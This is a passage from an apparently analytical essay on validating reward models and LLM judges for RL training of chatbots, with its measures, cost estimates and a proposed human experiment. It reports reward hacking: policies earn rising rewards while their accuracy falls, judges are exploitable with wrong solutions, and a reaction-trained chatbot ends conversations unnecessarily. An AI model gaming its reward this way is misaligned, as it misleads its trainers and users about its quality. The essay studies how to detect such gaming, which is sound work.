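The human check should compare replies to the same message, because GRPO learns from those comparisons. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four replies each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Some prompts get better replies than others, and a judge can raise the overall correlation by recognising those prompts. Picking the reply with the highest score achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that always picking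 the best reply would have achieved.

That judge also gave equal scores to 67% of pairs, which would leave GRPO with less to learn from. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures such ties directly, along with the quality of the policy trained with each judge.

A verifier for conversation would have to show more than good agreement with people before training. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, concludes that accuracy on such a benchmark is necessary for good RLHF but not sufficient. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on other prompts was a much poorer guide to the trained policy's quality than its accuracy on the training prompts.

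### The same comparison as training continues

A more accurate judge can train a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to choose the better of two stories, some after reasoning and others immediately. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak score from the same gold judge.

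A policy trained with one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a peak rating of 803, on a scale like the one used in chess, but fell to 501 by step 460. At the same step, a policy trained with the original version of that judge, before it was trained to judge stories, was rated 542.

The gold judge was itself a model, trained on Reddit votes, and it matched 79% of votes on stories outside its training data. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference. A small follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive. The study still shows why one measurement before training isn't enough.

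Researchers should instead plot people's preferences against how hard they have optimized the policy. The number of training steps is a crude measure of this, because a step can change a model a little or a lot. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses the KL divergence from the starting model:

KL = average, over the trained model's replies, of log(p_trained / p_start)

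Here p_trained and p_start are the probabilities the two models give to the same reply. KL is zero if the models are identical. The plot needs two lines, one for the training reward and one for the share of people who prefer the trained model to the starting model. The reward passes if that share doesn't start to fall anywhere in the range of KL the trainer plans to use.

The direction of the lines matters more than the gap between them. Yang and colleagues point out in their work on rubric dropout that a judge with a fixed bias shifts its whole line up or down, but can't make the gold line fall while the reward rises. A gold judge whose errors change as the policy changes could still give misleading results, which is another reason to use human judges.

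A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tested three early checkpoints of a legal-reasoning model on 84 cases with known answers.

| Training step | KL | Training reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

With so few cases, chance could explain part of the fall. But accuracy on a larger set of 320 cases fell by 43 points over the whole run, while the answers became longer and included more citations and legal jargon.

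### Searching for exploits

A random sample of replies will almost always miss rare exploits that training can find. Suppose one rollout in 100,000 contains an exploit. A sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including one such rollout, but R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would have included about 53, and each time the update could have reinforced the exploit.

The search for exploits therefore has to be deliberate, and one way to do it is to train a policy against the verifier. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) did this with school maths problems, which have known answers, and found that model judges with no special training were easy to exploit. The exploits were ordinary wrong solutions, so a search for strange words or symbols would have missed them.

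For conversation, attackers could start with questions that have a known answer, such as what Ruth would owe under her contract. They would train a policy to earn high rewards with false answers, using at least as much computation as the planned training run. After the developers repaired the verifier, a different team would attack it again. This test covers only factual errors, so people would have to judge whether highly rated replies were manipulative or useless.

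### Coverage, later outcomes and cost

An average can hide a group that the new reward serves badly. If 90% of users prefer the new model 57% of the time and the other 10% prefer it only 37% of the time, the overall figure is still 55%. Researchers should report the worst result for any topic, language or kind of user, along with the average. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on criteria that matter to particular users, and reports that its scores predicted the quality of the resulting policies better than other benchmarks did. Simulated users are a poor substitute for real users here, since they rated agents more generously than the 451 people in Zhou and colleagues' study did.

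Immediate approval is easy to measure on a large scale. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chatbot on a reward that predicted whether users would leave a "love" reaction, then randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which handled at least a million prompts. Versions trained with more weight on this reward received more love reactions, but the one with the most weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily. A million prompts are enough to count reactions precisely, but the reactions don't show whether users were better off a month later.

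The cost of a judge can be estimated from token prices. According to Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini costs $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs $3 and $15. If a judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300 for each rollout, scoring a run as long as R1-Zero's would cost about $2,600 with GPT-4o-mini and $56,000 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ten-turn conversations would cost more because they are longer to read. A judge that reasons at length is also expensive to run, and Liu and colleagues needed as many machines for theirs as for training the policy.

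### How to evaluate an evaluator

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes a careful check of an agent that grades whole codebases. The agent receives a specification and a program that another model wrote from it. It breaks the specification into a checklist, tests the program, and gives an overall score.

The team used 104 tasks, with up to four programs per task from a varied set of models. Each task came from a real software project that already had tests, so the share of tests a program passed roughly measured its true quality.

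Suppose the four programs for one task pass 90%, 70%, 40% and 20% of the tests, and the evaluator scores them 7, 8, 5 and 5. Three measures describe how well the evaluator did.

*Best-of-N accuracy* is how often the evaluator's favourite is really the best:

best-of-N accuracy = tasks where its top choice has the highest test score / all tasks

In the example, the evaluator chose the second-best program, so this task counts as a miss.

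*Regret* is how much quality the choice gave up:

regret = highest test score − test score of its top choice

Here that is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The team averages regret over all tasks.

*Rank correlation*, in the version called Kendall's τ, measures whether the evaluator puts all the programs in the right order:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs with different test scores

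Four programs make six pairs. The evaluator ordered four correctly and one wrongly, and gave the last pair equal scores, so τ = (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5. A perfect order gives 1, and random scores give about 0.

The Qwen Team improved the evaluator's instructions step by step, after seeing what it did wrong.

| Version | What the new instructions addressed | Best-of-N accuracy | Regret | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
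| 1 | Reading code without running it | 57.9% | 0.086 | 0.379 |
| 2 | Testing parts but not the whole program | 63.9% | 0.088 | 0.420 |
| 3 | Repairing the program or excusing its faults | 62.4% | 0.081 | 0.440 |
| 4 | Reading far more code than necessary | 67.4% | 0.089 | 0.473 |
| 5 | Added long lists of banned commands and further rules | 59.6% | 0.098 | 0.471 |

Best-of-N accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.4% over the first four versions, then fell to 59.6% when the team added more rules. The team concludes that too many rules overwhelmed the model.

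Regret, however, was slightly higher in version 4 than in version 1, because the evaluator made fewer wrong choices but worse ones. The average loss per miss (regret divided by the share of misses) rose from 0.20 to 0.27. Version 5 also hardly changed τ, which the team considers especially important for reinforcement learning.

Some of the change is probably chance, since each task counts for about one percentage point. In a later comparison, apparently the same model with the version 4 instructions scored only 62.6%, which cuts the gain over version 1 by about half. More of the rise in τ remained, with τ at 0.493 in that comparison.

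A good score on one measure doesn't ensure a good score on another. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the worst of four models at picking the best program (54.5%, compared with 67.3% for Qwen 3.7 Plus). Yet the programs DeepSeek scored 8 or higher passed slightly more of their tests on average (61.1%) than those Qwen scored 8 or higher (59.5%).

The team also tested whether the evaluator was useful in training. A model that imitated about 9,000 attempts approved by the evaluator scored 23.5 on a programming benchmark, compared with 21.6 for the same number of randomly chosen attempts. Imitating all 19,050 attempts gave 24.8 after longer training, so the evaluator's main benefit was to save computation. Because the model imitated a fixed set of attempts, it could not learn to exploit the evaluator.

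The check relied entirely on tests that programmers had already written, and nothing similar exists for Ruth's conversation. People would have to rank the replies instead. If five people compared each of six pairs of replies for 104 prompts, they would make 3,120 judgments, and researchers would need a new set whenever the policy changed much. People also disagree, so even an ideal evaluator couldn't match all of them.

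### One experiment

A single experiment could cover most of the six tests by comparing the new reward with ordinary RLHF.

1. Researchers start with one finished chat model. They train three copies with the new reward and three with RLHF, because a single run might do well or badly by luck.
2. Both methods get the same prompts, the same budget for human labels, and the same total compute. The total includes any judge or simulated user. With Liu and colleagues' reasoning judge, matching only the number of training steps would give the new method a large advantage.
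3. Researchers save each model at five points chosen in advance and record its KL from the starting model.
4. Each participant brings two real problems and discusses one with each model, in random order, without knowing which model is which. They then say which conversation helped more. Experts check the facts in a sample of conversations.
5. A separate group talks to only one model each and answers questions several weeks later. Someone who had used both models couldn't say which one had affected their life.

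Some participants should also compare each trained model with the starting model, in case both methods made it worse. If people prefer the new method at the early points and RLHF at the later ones, the new reward is useful for short training runs but isn't robust to longer ones. If people prefer the new method throughout but are no better off weeks later, the method has mostly just improved approval.

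### How many comparisons it would take

If the two methods are equally good, people should choose the new one 50% of the time. Suppose the true figure is 55%. The number of comparisons needed to detect this is

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / (0.55 − 0.50)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of finding a difference, in either direction, when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The sum in brackets is 0.98 + 0.42 = 1.40. Squaring it and dividing by 0.0025 gives about 780 comparisons. Detecting a 60% preference would take about 190 comparisons, and a 52% preference about 4,900.

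The comparisons have to be independent, so ten each from 78 people would provide less information than one each from 780 people. Ties increase the number of comparisons needed. In a small blind test in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of human raters preferred the trained model to its starting point in 50.7% of cases and the starting point in 8.7%, which leaves about 41% ties. At that rate, it would take about 1,300 comparisons to get 780 clear choices.

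Testing five checkpoints also raises the risk of a false positive. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Researchers can avoid this by naming one checkpoint in advance as the main test and using the others to show the trend.

The follow-up needs more people, because many things besides a chatbot affect how someone feels weeks later. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation in well-being would take about 1,570 people per model.

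At Akbulut and colleagues' rate of $8.70 per conversation, 780 comparisons at each of five checkpoints would cost about $68,000, and the conversations for the follow-up group would cost about another $27,000. Ties, expert checks, follow-up surveys and separate results for each language would increase the total.

### Is the standard too strict?

RLHF made chatbots much more useful even though it never met this standard. If developers had waited for a reward that passed all six tests, they might never have used it. Trainers cope with its imperfect reward models by stopping training early, as DeepSeek did.

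This is a good objection to making the tests a condition for using a new reward. To be worth using, a reward only needs to give better results than RLHF for the same cost, and the proposed experiment measures whether it does.

In mathematics, calling a reward "verifiable" suggests that a trainer can optimize it for thousands of steps and still expect a higher score to mean more correct answers. Wang and colleagues didn't show comparable reliability for the emotion scores they call verifiable. A developer who uses the word should at least show that people still prefer higher-scoring responses as training continues and that a deliberate search finds no serious exploits of the reward.

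Maths checkers make errors too, but researchers can measure those errors cheaply, in bulk, against known answers.

### How the published attempts compare

In the table, "shown" means an experiment gave at least limited evidence of passing. "Not shown" means the evidence was negative, indirect or too narrow. "Not tested" means no experiment described so far included the test.

| Reward | People outside training | Continued training | Search for exploits | Coverage | Later outcomes | Cost |
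|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics (*Rubrics as Rewards* and follow-ups) | Not tested | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not tested | Shown |
| A critic that looks for flaws (*RLAC*) | Not tested | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not tested | Shown |
| Choosing between two replies (Zhang and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not shown | Not tested | Shown |
| Keywords from a good answer (RLVRR) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not shown | Not tested | Shown |
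| A simulated user's emotions (RLVER) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not shown | Not tested | Shown |
| Probability of a person's real reply (Gandhi and colleagues) | Shown | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Shown |
| Predicted love reactions (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) | Not shown | Not shown | Not tested | Not shown | Not shown | Shown |
| Live reactions to a coding model (Cursor's Composer) | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not tested | Not tested | Shown |

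Every reward passes the cost criterion, because researchers have trained a policy with each one. The only "shown" for human preference rests on a very small test. The last two rewards were tested with real users, but those trials mainly measured what training had rewarded. *RLAC*'s critic searches for flaws in the policy's replies, but passing in the exploit column would require a separate search for flaws the critic misses.
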